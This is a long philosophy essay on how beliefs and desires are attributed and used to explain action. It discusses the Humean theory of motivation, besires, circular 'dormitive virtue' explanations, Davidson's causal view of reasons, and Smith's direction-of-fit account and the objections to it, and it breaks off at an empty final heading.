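# Attributing beliefs and desires independently of action, and why explanations by hybrid mental states can fail

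## Belief, desire and the explanation of action

People usually explain what someone did by naming something the person wanted and something the person believed. Philosophers call this belief-desire explanation. It long dominated philosophy and psychology, and economists still build on it. A belief, here, is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, and it can be true or false. A desire is a state that disposes an agent to bring something about. Philosophers use "desire" for any kind of wanting, including a craving, a dutiful wish to be polite, or a dread of missing a flight.

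We explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, but we mostly find out what they believe and desire by watching how they act. This raises the question of what entitles us to attribute one belief or desire to them rather than another.

### One action, several explanations

Alston's *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions* (1986) discusses the example of a man who opens a refrigerator in order to get some beer. This explanation mentions neither a belief nor a desire, but any listener can infer that the man wanted some beer and believed that opening the refrigerator was a good way to get some. Speakers often give less than half of the explanation and leave the rest to context. "He left the meeting because it was 8:00" mentions only a time, and we fill in that he wanted to be somewhere else at about that hour and believed he had to leave by eight to get there.

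Neither a belief nor a desire explains an action alone. A man who doesn't want a beer can be certain that there is one in the refrigerator and still walk past it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives a medical example, in which a person judges that an antibiotic is the most effective cure for an infection but feels no pull to take it. She may well take it if she also believes that she has the infection, and either wants a cure or judges that she ought to treat herself for her own good. The trouble over morality starts with that last alternative, where a judgement takes the place of a desire. Desire without the relevant belief is also not enough. A man who badly wants a beer but thinks he drank the last one yesterday leaves the refrigerator shut and perhaps goes to the shop.

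Beliefs and desires both come in degrees. According to Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), an agent's motivation to do something increases with the strength of the desire and with how probable the agent thinks it is that the act will satisfy it. The agent then starts on whatever he is most motivated to do. Decision theory represents degrees of belief as credences, which are probabilities from 0 to 1, and how much an agent values an outcome as a number called a utility. Suppose the man loses 2 units of utility by getting out of the chair. If a beer is worth 10 to him and his credence that there is one in the refrigerator is 0.5, going to look is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than 2, so he gets up. If his credence is only 0.1, looking is worth 1 and he stays put. But he also gets up if a beer is worth just 4 to him and his credence is 0.9, since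 looking is then worth 3.6. Someone who sees him get up therefore cannot tell whether he wants a beer a lot but is unsure there is one, or wants it less but is nearly sure.

The contents of the two states can vary too, and much more widely. The same arm pulls open the same door if:

- he wants water, and believes there is a jug on the top shelf;
- he wants to know whether the bulb still works, and believes that it lights when the door opens;
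- he wants to avoid a guest who has just come into the kitchen, and believes that the open door will hide him.

Each of these pairs makes sense of the act as well as the one about beer does. We seldom notice the alternatives because we seldom see an act without its surroundings, and because we tend to describe it in terms that already assume a particular desire, such as "fetching a beer". Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, avoids this by using "behaviour" only for bodily movement, so the term covers the paths a man's fingers follow and the forces they exert, but not his signing a cheque.

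The man may also have several of the pairs at once. He could want a beer, be mildly curious about the bulb and be keen to avoid the guest, yet have opened the door only because of the guest. We can have many reasons for an act but act on only one of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, this is why Davidson took explanation by reasons to be a form of causal explanation, in which the reason we acted on is the one that caused the act.

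Even when a belief and a desire cause an act, they may not give its purpose. Alston repeats a well-known case in which a man wants to inherit a fortune and believes that he will inherit it if he kills his uncle. The belief and the desire upset him so much that he drives badly and kills the uncle by accident. They caused the death, but he did not kill his uncle in order to inherit. Alston also doubts that a statement of purpose is about causes that come before the act at all. When someone opening a window says that it is to get some fresh air, the remark seems to be about what the person is trying to do now, and Alston looks for an influence that guides the act while it is going on. On either view, we need to know which of the person's beliefs and desires produced or guided the act, not only which ones the person had.

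The door opens in all four cases, so we cannot tell them apart by its opening. An independent criterion would help, meaning a ground for attributing a state that we can check without using the action we want the state to explain. If the man remarked an hour ago that the kitchen bulb had been flickering, his remark is a ground of this kind, though not a conclusive one.

### The Humean theory of motivation

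The Humean theory of motivation holds that action always needs a desire as well as a belief, and that the two are distinct states. It is named after David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that reason is the slave of the passions. Most philosophers who write on motivation probably still accept some version of it.

In the lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Holton (2009) describes how the thought that beliefs are not sufficient to move an agent developed into the claim that desires are necessary. If a belief is not enough, something else has to be present, but it takes a further argument to show that this is a desire. Holton suggests that it could instead be an intention, which plausibly motivates us and yet is under our control in a way that desires are not. Holton attributes the stronger claim partly to psychologists of a broadly behaviourist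 outlook, who wanted to tie mental notions to things they could observe. They could accept desires as a scientific notion because desires show themselves in action. Economists reached a similar position with revealed preference theory, in which an agent's choices reveal what the agent prefers.

The Humean theory is true by definition if "desire" means anything that gets a person to act. Sinhababu wants a theory that could turn out false, and so identifies desire by other features besides its effect on action. One is pleasure when the desired thing becomes more likely or comes vividly to mind. Another is its effect on attention, as when a hungry person walks into a kitchen and notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table. Sinhababu also presents the theory as a truth about human beings, and allows that creatures with a different psychology are possible. Other Humeans take it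 to be a truth about what action is, which would rule such creatures out.

The usual argument for keeping beliefs and desires distinct is that they differ in direction of fit. Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires move the agent to change it.

### The puzzle about moral judgement

Moral judgements are a problem for this view. Suppose a woman judges that it would be right to keep a promise, even though a stranger needs her help. Her judgement looks like a belief, because it seems to describe how things stand, she can argue for it, and she may be wrong. But it also seems to motivate her, and her motivation usually changes when the judgement does. If she decides that helping the stranger matters more, she will ordinarily become inclined to help instead of keeping the promise.

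The philosopher Michael Smith emphasized this shift. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of his argument, Jones thinks abortion is wrong and has joined protests outside a clinic, but Thomson persuades her otherwise. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person, without first asking whether she had also acquired a new desire. We would not expect a belief about antibiotics to change someone's behavior on its own in this way.

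Hume had already turned the contrast into an argument. Morals produce and prevent actions, reason by itself cannot, and so the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. As Eggers points out in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, the argument rests on two claims, one about the power of moral judgement and one about the powerlessness of reason. Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) gave the puzzle the form in which most people now meet it. Sinhababu's summary of it comes to three claims:

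1. Moral judgements are beliefs. (This is cognitivism.)
2. Moral judgements motivate by themselves. (This is internalism.)
3. No belief motivates by itself. (This follows from the Humean theory.)

Each claim is plausible, but together they imply that there are no moral judgements. Since people evidently do make moral judgements, at least one of the claims must be rejected or weakened.

Noncognitivists reject the first claim. On their view a moral judgement expresses a desire or something like one, which explains why it motivates but makes it harder to explain how it could be true or mistaken. Externalists reject the second claim. They think that a moral judgement motivates only people who also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to be moral, and they point to the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgements sincerely but does not care. They still have to explain why motivation follows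 judgement as reliably as it does in people like Jones.

Anti-Humeans reject the third claim but disagree about what should replace it. Some hold that a moral belief can motivate a person directly, while others hold that it produces a desire and the two then motivate together. Smith tried to keep all three claims in a softened form. He proposed that to judge an act right is to judge that one would want to do it if one were fully rational, and that rational people tend to acquire the desires they judge they would then have. Sinhababu's version of the Humean theory rules out this proposal because it includes a second principle, that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire.

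### Besires

Another way to give up the third claim is to deny that the judgement has to be either a belief or a desire. It could be a "besire", a single state said to be both belief-like and desire-like. Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, credits the word to J. E. J. Altham, who used it in his 1986 essay "The Legacy of Emotivism". If the woman's judgement about her promise is a besire, the same state represents keeping the promise as right and moves her to keep it. She needs no further desire, and yet her judgement can still be true or false.

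A besire has to be a single state. The man at the refrigerator has both a belief and a desire, but he could lose either and keep the other. He may learn that there is no beer and still want one. Edwards quotes the philosopher Nick Zangwill, who insists that besires are not "gerrymandered mereological sums of two states", a belief and a desire that could each occur alone. So even if everyone who judged a promise binding also wanted to keep it, that would not establish that anyone has besires, because a Humean can agree that some beliefs and desires nearly always occur together.

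Edwards notes that a besire can be defined either as a single state that is both a belief and a desire, or by its function, as whatever single state accounts for both the objectivity of moral judgements and their power to motivate. The second definition is looser and allows for states that are not strictly beliefs or desires. Both definitions leave open whether anyone has a besire, and Edwards does not argue that anyone does. Smith thought the idea incoherent. Besires are only one kind of hybrid state, meaning a single state, moral or not, to which someone has attributed both a representing and a motivating role.

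### What an attitude is, and how we know of it

Two questions that arise throughout this discussion are easy to confuse: what makes it true that an agent has a certain belief, desire or besire, and what evidence could show that the agent has it.

Lewis uses a thought experiment to separate the question of how physical facts determine a person's beliefs and desires from the question of how we discover what those beliefs and desires are. In it, we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles that compose him, but nothing yet about his mind, and we have to work out what he believes and desires. The all-knowing investigator serves only to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", and Lewis says that the problem is not a real-life task of finding out about Karl.

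Lewis answers that Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever best satisfies the principles of our common-sense theory of persons. One principle requires them to give Karl good reasons for what he does. But as Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis held that quite different assignments of belief and desire can fit an agent's behaviour equally well, even when we count everything the agent would have done given other evidence. So Lewis added limits on what a person can intelligibly believe or want. If one assignment gives Karl ordinary wants and another gives him a basic craving for a saucer of mud, then other things being equal the first is correct. For Lewis, these limits are part of what makes the attribution true, not just a sensible rule for guessing, and if two assignments satisfy the principles equally well and none does better, there is no further fact about which is right.

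Other philosophers answer the first question by defining a desire as a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire reports an objection from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and the belief itself disposes her to serve that way, though she does not want to double fault. If Stampe is right, a disposition to act is not enough to make a desire, even if it is usually a good sign of one.

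What a mental state is and how we can tell that someone has it are separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the other. Solubility in water is a disposition to dissolve, but we can know that a sugar lump is soluble without wetting it, because we know that it is sugar. Similarly, desires could be dispositions to act, and we could still have evidence for them that does not come from the act in question. Conversely, a man's saying that he wants a beer is decent evidence that he does, but it is not what makes it so. The definition of a besire answers only the first question. When a woman judges that she ought to keep her promise and then keeps it, an onlooker has seen what a besire would lead to, but a belief and a separate desire would have led to the same thing.

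## When an explanation by belief and desire only restates the action

Suppose someone says that a man took a beer from the refrigerator because he wanted one. If the speaker's only evidence for the desire is that the man got the beer, we learn very little from the explanation. Critics of belief-desire explanation have long compared such explanations to the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep.

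### The dormitive virtue

In a mock examination in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a panel of doctors asks a candidate why opium makes people sleep. He answers in comic Latin that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors applaud and admit him to the profession. "Virtue" here means a power, and jokes about such powers were popular at the time. According to *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012), Pascal made fun of the "opening virtue" of a key and the "attractive virtue" of a hook. In each case someone identifies a power only by its result and then uses the power to explain that result.

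Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the candidate's answer. One complaint, as Taylor explains in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, is that it is circular. If having a dormitive virtue is just regularly putting people to sleep, then the candidate has said that opium puts people to sleep because it puts people to sleep. He could avoid the circle by insisting that the virtue is a separate thing in the opium that causes the sleep, but then the virtue is mysterious, because he can tell us nothing else about it. Another complaint is that he leaves out the mechanism. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble peptides the body makes and bind to opiate receptors in the brain. Someone who knows this can predict that a drug blocking those receptors, such as naloxone, should stop opium from working, and naloxone does.

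Still, the candidate's answer has some value, because it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the sleepers or the room they are lying in. Taylor also considers the explanation that Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah had not. This explanation mentions the same power but is better than the candidate's, because it identifies a difference between the two women that explains why Laura fell asleep first. Taylor thinks that whether such explanations are good enough depends partly on who is asking. A clinician usually wants a mechanism, while a metaphysician may be content with a power, provided that the power exists and the pattern depends on it.

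"He wanted a beer" also implies that the man acted on purpose and was not sleepwalking. But we often know that already. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009), many philosophers hold that having reasons of one's own is part of what makes something an intentional action. If they are right, anyone who knows that the man opened the refrigerator intentionally also knows that he had some desire which opening it was meant to serve. "He wanted to open it" adds next to nothing. "He wanted a beer" adds more, because he might have wanted water or a look at the bulb, but the speaker needs some reason to think he wanted beer. So how empty an explanation is depends on what the listener already knows and what evidence the speaker has.

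### Do we always do what we most desire?

The objection that belief-desire explanations only restate the action is more serious when someone turns such explanations into a general law. The philosopher Richard Chappell once accepted the thesis that people always act to fulfil their strongest desires, given their beliefs. Chappell's *Dimensions of Desire* (2008) argues that it is either trivial or false, depending on how we measure a desire's strength.

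Suppose we measure a desire's strength by its eventual effect on behaviour. A woman comes home tired and wants both to go for a run and to lie on the sofa. If she lies down, we say her desire for the sofa was stronger, and if she goes running, we say the opposite. The thesis that people always do what they most desire then can't fail, but we can't tell what she most desires until she has acted. If we instead measure strength by how strong the desire feels, the thesis is false, because people sometimes resist what tempts them most. A man giving up smoking may feel his craving much more vividly than any wish to be healthy, and still not smoke.

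Chappell also considers how far people endorse an end when they reflect on it. The thesis is false on this measure too, since we do not always pursue the ends we think best. Davidson gives the extreme example of a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. The man might give in without believing, even at that moment, that drinking the paint was worth doing.

An explanation by belief and desire is trivial if the act it explains is our only measure of how strong the desire was, but we can also use other acts. The man in the earlier example loses 2 units of utility by getting out of his chair, and we can assume he believes whatever his wife tells him about the chance that there is a beer left. He gets up when she says the chance is 0.5, so half the value of a beer is more than 2, and a beer is worth more than 4 to him. He stays put when she says 0.1, so a beer is worth less than 20. We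 can now predict that he will get up if she says 0.6, since 0.6 × 4 is 2.4, and stay put if she says 0.05. If he stays put at 0.6, we have made a mistake somewhere.

This only works if he wants a beer about as much each time and getting up takes the same effort. Chappell suspects that people's decisions are highly sensitive to trivial changes in the situation. If so, desires whose strength we measure by their effects would have no stable existence before the act. This is an empirical claim, and it is probably truer of a choice between two biscuits than of a wish to see one's children. The thesis also becomes trivial again if we say after every failed prediction that the man must have wanted the beer less that day.

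A reader who commented on Chappell's post defended the thesis by comparing it to "survival of the fittest". If the fittest are by definition those that survive, the slogan is trivial, yet biologists use it to construct testable hypotheses. The reader added that when a body does not accelerate as the known forces require, physicists suppose that there is another force, and that this is how they came to postulate dark matter. Chappell replied that there is more to evolutionary theory than the slogan, and reasonably asked what hypotheses the thesis about desire helps anyone to construct that would not follow from the weaker claim that desires have some motivating force. The comparison with dark matter also seems to favour Chappell. Astronomers who posit dark matter to explain how galaxies rotate can look for its other effects, such as the bending of light, but if we posit a desire only to account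 for one act, we have no other effects to look for.

In reply to the claim that the thesis is false if we go by felt strength, a defender could say that the smoker's wish to be healthy was the stronger desire, though a calmer one. Hume allowed for this by distinguishing calm passions from weak ones. But we then need evidence that the calm desire was stronger. If the only evidence is that the man left the packet shut, the thesis is trivial again. If he has also thrown out his ashtrays, paid for a course and stopped meeting his friends at the bar where they all smoke, the defender has some independent support.

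This suggests an option that Chappell's dilemma leaves out. The strength of a desire could have several signs, including how vivid the desire feels and what the person does on other occasions, without being defined by any one of them. The thesis that we always do what we most desire would then have content, though it might well still be false. Suppose the man does all these things to give up smoking, and then smokes one evening. A defender of the thesis who insists that the craving must have been stronger at that moment may have no evidence for this except that he smoked.

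### Can a desire cause what it makes us do?

In the 1950s and early 1960s several philosophers used the close tie between desire and action to argue that desires do not cause actions. A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961) starts from the principle that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. A spark can cause an explosion because we can describe the spark fully without implying that anything exploded. But it seems that part of wanting the light on is being inclined to do what one thinks will turn it on. If so, the desire and the action are not logically distinct, and the desire can't be the cause. This is known as the logical connection argument. For Melden, a reason explains an action by letting us see it as an action of a certain kind. When we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn, we understand what he was doing without identifying a cause.

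The best-known reply is Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson agrees that giving a reason often redescribes the action, but points out that we can redescribe an event by mentioning its cause. For example, saying that an injured man was burned redescribes his injury in terms of its cause, but the injury and its cause are still two things. Logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. If A caused B, we can call A "the cause of B" and say that the cause of B caused B. This sentence is true by logic alone, but A still caused B.

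Davidson also denies that desires are as closely tied to action as the argument supposes. Even if wanting the light on simply meant being disposed to do whatever one believed would turn it on, mentioning the desire would still give some information. Saying that a lump dissolved because it is water-soluble adds something to saying that putting it in water caused it to dissolve, although describing its crystalline structure would add more. Desires also differ from solubility, if solubility is defined by a single test, because a desire shows itself in feelings and in actions that it gives the person no reason to do. A man who wants a promotion may snap at his children when a colleague gets it, though snapping at them won't help him get promoted.

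Davidson holds that the reason we act on is the one that causes the act. This view also explains how we can be mistaken about our own motives. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to have him out of the way, and may sincerely but wrongly believe that the motive was mercy. If reasons do not cause actions, it is hard to say what the poisoner is wrong about.

Davidson's reply persuaded most philosophers that a desire can cause an action even if we describe the desire by what it leads to. But "the cause of B caused B" is an uninformative explanation. The dormitive virtue of opium might be a real cause of sleep, if the phrase just refers to whatever in opium puts people to sleep. So an explanation can name a real cause and still be almost uninformative. Davidson's reply also doesn't give us a way to find out which of the poisoner's two desires moved him.

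The reply also leaves open what sort of cause a belief or desire is. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, distinguishes two ways an act may be related to a belief. The act may depend on the belief, in that the person would not have done it without the belief, or the belief may produce the act, as a working part of the mechanism that generates it. In Curry's example, a niece freely confesses a wrongdoing to her mother, and would not have done so if she had not believed that her mother loved her unconditionally. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle could accept this, because he took a belief to be a broad pattern in how someone acts, thinks and feels. Curry argues that this dependence is enough for the belief to explain the confession, and that there is no good evidence that people ordinarily think of beliefs as producing acts. Davidson's own view was subtler than the one psychologists often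 attribute to him. He thought of a belief as a standing state, and of the event that triggers an act as something like a driver's noticing that the turn is coming up.

If Curry is right, we can have good evidence for the niece's belief without knowing anything about the mechanism in her head. It may be enough to know that she tells her mother about everything important in her life and feels safe with her.

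### Why behaviourists could not define beliefs one at a time

What a belief makes someone do depends on what that person wants. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, in separate books published in 1957, raised this objection to behaviourist definitions of belief. Some behaviourists had hoped to define each mental state by its characteristic behaviour, as solubility in water can be defined by dissolving. Ryle thought that someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will, among many other things, skate warily and warn other skaters. A skater with that belief will skate warily if she wants to stay dry, but if she wants to drown, she may head for the middle. If she wants a rival to drown, she may call out that the ice is safe. Even her saying that the ice is thin is not a reliable sign that she believes it, because it depends on her wanting to tell the truth.

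If the behaviourist repairs the definition of the belief by adding a desire, the definitions of the two rely on each other. Believing that the ice is thin becomes a disposition to skate warily if one wants to stay dry, and wanting to stay dry is then naturally defined as a disposition to skate warily if one believes that the ice is thin. Both definitions also need further conditions. The skater must believe that going slowly will help, and she must not want something else more, such as to reach a child who has fallen in. The list has no obvious end, and everything on it is another belief or desire. Solubility has conditions too, since a lump of sugar won't dissolve in water that already holds as much sugar as it can, but a chemist can state these conditions without mentioning solubility.

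Many later philosophers, including Lewis, responded by defining beliefs, desires and other states together, by how the whole set connects what people perceive with what they do. This removes the circularity. It also weakens Melden's argument, because if no desire implies an action by itself, a desire and an action lack the logical connection the argument requires.

When a prediction based on beliefs and desires fails, we can blame any of the states involved. Suppose we say that a skater wants to stay dry, and then she races across thin ice. Perhaps she didn't want to stay dry, or she did but thought the ice was thick, or thought she would be safe if she went fast enough. If we have no separate check on any of these, we can keep whichever attribution we like and change the others.

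### Rosenberg and Gauker

The philosopher of science Alexander Rosenberg thinks this is why belief-desire psychology has not improved. In *Economics—Mathematical Politics or Science of Diminishing Returns?* (1994), he says the mark of a science is that its practitioners learn from their earlier predictions to make more precise ones. He thinks economists can predict specific events no better than people could in Adam Smith's time, and he blames their reliance on beliefs and desires, which they call expectations and preferences.

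Suppose an economist predicts that a family will save more when interest rates rise, but it spends more instead. To learn from the mistake, she has to find out whether she was wrong about the family's expectations, its preferences, or how the two lead to action. But if her only evidence is the family's behaviour, she can work out its expectations only by assuming its preferences, and vice versa. By contrast, a physicist who distrusts a mercury thermometer can check it against one that works on a different principle.

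Rosenberg's case also draws on Davidson. According to MacKay's (1983) *The Incredibility of Rejecting Belief-Desire-Action Explanations*, Rosenberg believes philosophers have shown that our terms for the causes and effects of human action do not pick out natural kinds, the groupings in nature to which laws apply. Davidson had similarly said that a hurricane can cause a catastrophe, but it would be silly to look for a law connecting hurricanes with catastrophes, because the precise laws use quite different concepts. He likewise thought we can't sharpen our rough generalizations about reasons and actions into laws that yield accurate predictions. But he did not conclude that reasons fail to explain actions, since we can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law about which blows break which windows.

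So Rosenberg and Davidson agree about the prospects for laws but disagree about how much this matters. Davidson seems right about single explanations, since people knew that rocks break windows long before anyone had a theory of fracture. Rosenberg's complaint about progress is harder to answer this way, because knowing that a particular desire caused a particular act does not by itself help us predict the next one. A better answer would be to find a separate check on what people believe or want. *An Assessment of the Scientific Standing of Economics* raises the possibility that psychological research will someday bear on how people form expectations, a main point of dispute among macroeconomists. If it did, economists would no longer have to infer expectations from the behaviour they were trying to predict.

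Rosenberg (2025), in *Solving the explanation paradox*, argues that these explanations are so persuasive because humans evolved to interpret one another by beliefs and desires, and keep doing so well outside the situations where this is effective. If this is true, our feeling that such an explanation must be right is poor evidence that it is. But on this account the method does work in some situations, presumably including everyday dealings with other people. If a friend has bought a ticket for the 9:15 train and says she wants to catch it, we can be fairly confident that she will be at the station at 9:10.

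Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that beliefs and desires are theoretical posits, which we postulate to explain and predict behaviour, much as physicists postulated electrons. Christopher Gauker rejects this assumption. He finds no clear account of how beliefs and desires might generate actions, and he denies that principles of rationality lead from an agent's beliefs and desires to a choice. Decision theory does derive a choice, but only from numbers for how strongly the agent believes and desires things, and we rarely have such numbers unless we have inferred them from choices.

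Gauker proposes instead that attributing a belief to someone is, in a certain sense, making an assertion on that person's behalf, and that attributing a desire is issuing a command on that person's behalf. When a woman in a café says "My father wants the soup", she is ordering for him. If she adds that he thinks it is vegetarian, she is asserting that for him. On this view, beliefs and desires are real in the way money is, because objective norms govern them. Gauker thinks that attributions can still explain what people do, but that we should not expect to derive predictions from them by assuming that people are rational.

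This fits the café example well, but it is harder to apply to a burglar who believes that the safe is behind a painting and would never admit it. A detective who attributes that belief to him is not speaking for him in any ordinary sense, and she attributes it partly to predict which room he will enter. Gauker's view also does not remove the need for evidence, since someone who speaks for another person can get it wrong; the father, for example, may have wanted the salad.

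### Three conditions for an attribution that adds something

Davidson mentions claustrophobia as a reason for leaving a cocktail party. Suppose a man leaves one early, and a guest says that the man was afraid of being shut in. If this explanation meets three conditions, we learn more from it than that the man wanted to leave.

1. There is evidence for it apart from the action. The man might always take the stairs to his sixth-floor office, for example. Evidence of this kind can include other actions, and we usually have to assume something about his beliefs and desires to interpret them (he might take the stairs for exercise). But his leaving the party can't be the whole of it.

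2. It predicts something further. If the man is afraid of being shut in, he should stay longer when the hosts hold their next party in the garden. Such a prediction need not specify his movements, just as, in an example from Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, we can predict that a hungry animal will go after a rabbit "somehow".

3. It could have turned out false. A prediction is not enough for this, because the guest can always rescue the claim by changing something else. If the man leaves the garden party just as early, she could say that the high hedges made him feel trapped. That may be true, but she needs some evidence for it besides his leaving, and she should be able to say what would change her mind.

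An attribution must meet these conditions to be informative, but it can be true without meeting them. A man may have a fear that shows itself only once in his life, so the guest could be right by luck. An attribution that meets the conditions can still be false, but we then have a chance to discover the mistake. If the man leaves the garden party early and then rides home happily in a packed lift and a small car, he probably isn't claustrophobic, and he may have left because he dislikes the hosts.

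## Direction of fit, and whether one state can have both

If someone says that a man left a party because he was afraid of being shut in, we know roughly what other evidence to look for, such as whether he avoids lifts. It is harder to know what evidence would show whether he was moved by a belief, a desire, or a single state that is both. Many philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit, which is a difference in what happens, or what ought to happen, when the state and the world do not match.

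### Anscombe's shopping list

Philosophers usually trace the idea of direction of fit to a story in G. E. M. Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes around town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both lists but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his record by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". The shopper has to go back to the shop, because his mistake was in what he did and changing his list wouldn't correct it. The same would be true if his wife had written the list, although it would then be an order and not an expression of his own intention.

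The two lists may match word for word, so the difference lies in how each relates to the shopping. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this difference is now called "direction of fit". Later philosophers compared a belief to the detective's record and a desire to the shopper's list. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that this was not Anscombe's point. Anscombe wrote about intentions and orders, not desires, and contrasted a mistake in judgement with a mistake in performance. A man who wants butter but leaves it on the shelf because it costs too much has made neither mistake, though his desire is unsatisfied.

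### Smith's definition

In Mark Platts's much-quoted version of the contrast, we should change our beliefs to fit the world but, "crudely", change the world to fit our desires. "Crudely" obscures a difficulty with the claim about desires, since, as Frost points out, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit someone's desire to murder out of curiosity.

Michael Smith avoids the word "should". According to Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Smith wanted to analyse normative judgements in terms of desire, which would have been circular if he had already defined desire in normative terms. So Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) replaces the metaphor with a claim about tendencies. If a person believes that p and then perceives that not p, her belief tends to disappear. If she desires that p, her desire tends to survive the same perception and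 disposes her to make p true. Smith repeated the definition in *The Moral Problem*, where he said that it was rough and gave only part of the difference between belief and desire.

A man believes there is a beer in the refrigerator and wants one. He opens the door and sees only milk. He loses the belief but keeps the desire, which may lead him to go to the shop.

Smith's account of belief gives us something to check besides the act we want to explain. We can show the man the empty shelf and see whether he still thinks there is a beer on it. To interpret his reaction, we have to assume something about what he wants, since he might keep searching only to please his wife. But we do not have to rely on the fact that he opened the door.

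Smith's account of desire is less helpful. Many other states also endure when a person sees that not p, such as imagining that p or assuming it for the sake of argument. So desires differ from these states mainly in disposing a person to bring p about, and this is a disposition to act. If our only evidence for the disposition is that the man opened the refrigerator, then we have explained his opening it by something that disposed him to open it. His trip to the shop is better evidence because it is a different act. The belief that there was a beer in the refrigerator can't explain the trip, since he no longer has that belief.

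### Smith's argument for the Humean theory

Smith uses the definition to argue that action always needs a desire. By a "motivating reason" he means a psychological state that explains why someone acts. The argument has three steps:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

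It follows that nobody has a motivating reason without a desire. In Smith's view a motivating reason also includes a belief about means.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) answers the objection that people rarely think about their own desires when they act. Someone who helps a neighbour thinks that the neighbour is in need, not that helping would satisfy a desire. Smith replies that the need is in the foreground of the helper's thinking, while the desire to help people in need, and the belief that this is a way to do so, are in the background and cause the act. The need motivates the helper in a sense, but only because of its relation to that desire and belief. Smith adds that creatures that cannot deliberate also act, and that we still need desires and beliefs to explain what they do. He has changed many of his other views since 1994, but he still takes motivating reasons to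 be pairs of distinct desires and beliefs.

*Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply published in the same journal and year as Smith's paper, denied that his arguments settled the dispute in the Humeans' favour. In 2008 the philosopher Mary Clayton Coleman objected that no single conception of direction of fit supports every step of Smith's argument. Two possible definitions show how this could happen. Suppose that a state the world must fit is one that disposes a person to bring something about. Anyone with a goal is then plausibly in such a state, but we can't assume that the state is always a desire and never a belief, because whether a moral belief can dispose someone to act is the point in dispute. Suppose instead that the state must also persist when the person sees that the thing has not come about. This makes it less like a belief, but it is no longer clear that everyone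 with a goal is in such a state. A runner may aim to win a race and give up the aim as soon as she sees that she is losing.

A defender of the conclusion can answer apparent counterexamples by saying that people are sometimes unaware of their desires, which is probably true. But if the only evidence for such a desire is the act, the theory becomes trivial in the same way as the thesis that we always do what we most desire.

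### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

Smith's definition relies on the notion of a perception, and Sobel and Copp (2001) argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that no reading of that notion works. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what looks like a puddle ahead, but she has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. So if a perception is just how things look, it need not weaken a belief that it contradicts. If we require instead that the driver perceive that the road is wet, the definition becomes circular, because we would not say that she perceives this unless she also believes it. Requiring only that she take the appearance as evidence that the road is wet is also circular, because taking it as evidence means believing that it counts in favour of the road's being wet.

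Law rejects a possible defence of Smith, on which the driver's belief does have a tendency to disappear but her knowledge of mirages blocks that tendency. In Law's example, a teacher draws two parallel lines on the board, checks with a metre stick that they are equal, and then adds the strokes at the ends that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal, but the teacher still believes that they are equal. Law thinks we have no reason to suppose that this belief has even a blocked tendency to disappear.

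The driver and the teacher are both being sensible, but some beliefs survive evidence that should weaken them. Sobel and Copp describe Fred, who remains sure that it won't rain even after he sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain. Fred's state resembles a desire for dry weather by Smith's definition, yet it seems plain that he has a belief, though a foolish one. Some desires also disappear when they should endure. Sue says that she wants the 49ers to win, but she stops wanting it whenever they start to lose. It would be strange to conclude that she never wanted them to win and only believed that they would.

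Smith suggested that a willingness to bet could help identify awkward desires, since someone who desires that p should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with p as its prize. Sobel and Copp reply that some desires cannot be satisfied in this way. For example, Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents, and a win awarded by lottery would not satisfy that desire.

These objections damage Smith's definition more than the test we can draw from it. Circularity is a serious fault in an account of what a belief is, but it matters less if we only want to find out whether a particular person has a particular belief. We can ask the driver beforehand whether she trusts her eyes on hot roads, or watch how she deals with other mirages. If we know that she trusts her eyes in a given situation, and her apparent belief still doesn't change when she sees that it is false, we have some reason to doubt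 that it is a belief. We have attributed one belief to test for another, but we inferred neither from the act we want to explain.

The cases of Fred and Sue weaken the test, since a belief can fail it and a desire can pass it. We then need other signs to tell them apart. If Fred hangs out his washing under the black clouds, he probably believes that it will stay dry, because merely wishing for dry weather would give him no reason to risk the sheets. Sobel and Copp likewise suspect that beliefs and desires are distinguished by a variety of roles, including their roles in inference, rather than by a single difference in direction of fit.

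### Norms instead of tendencies

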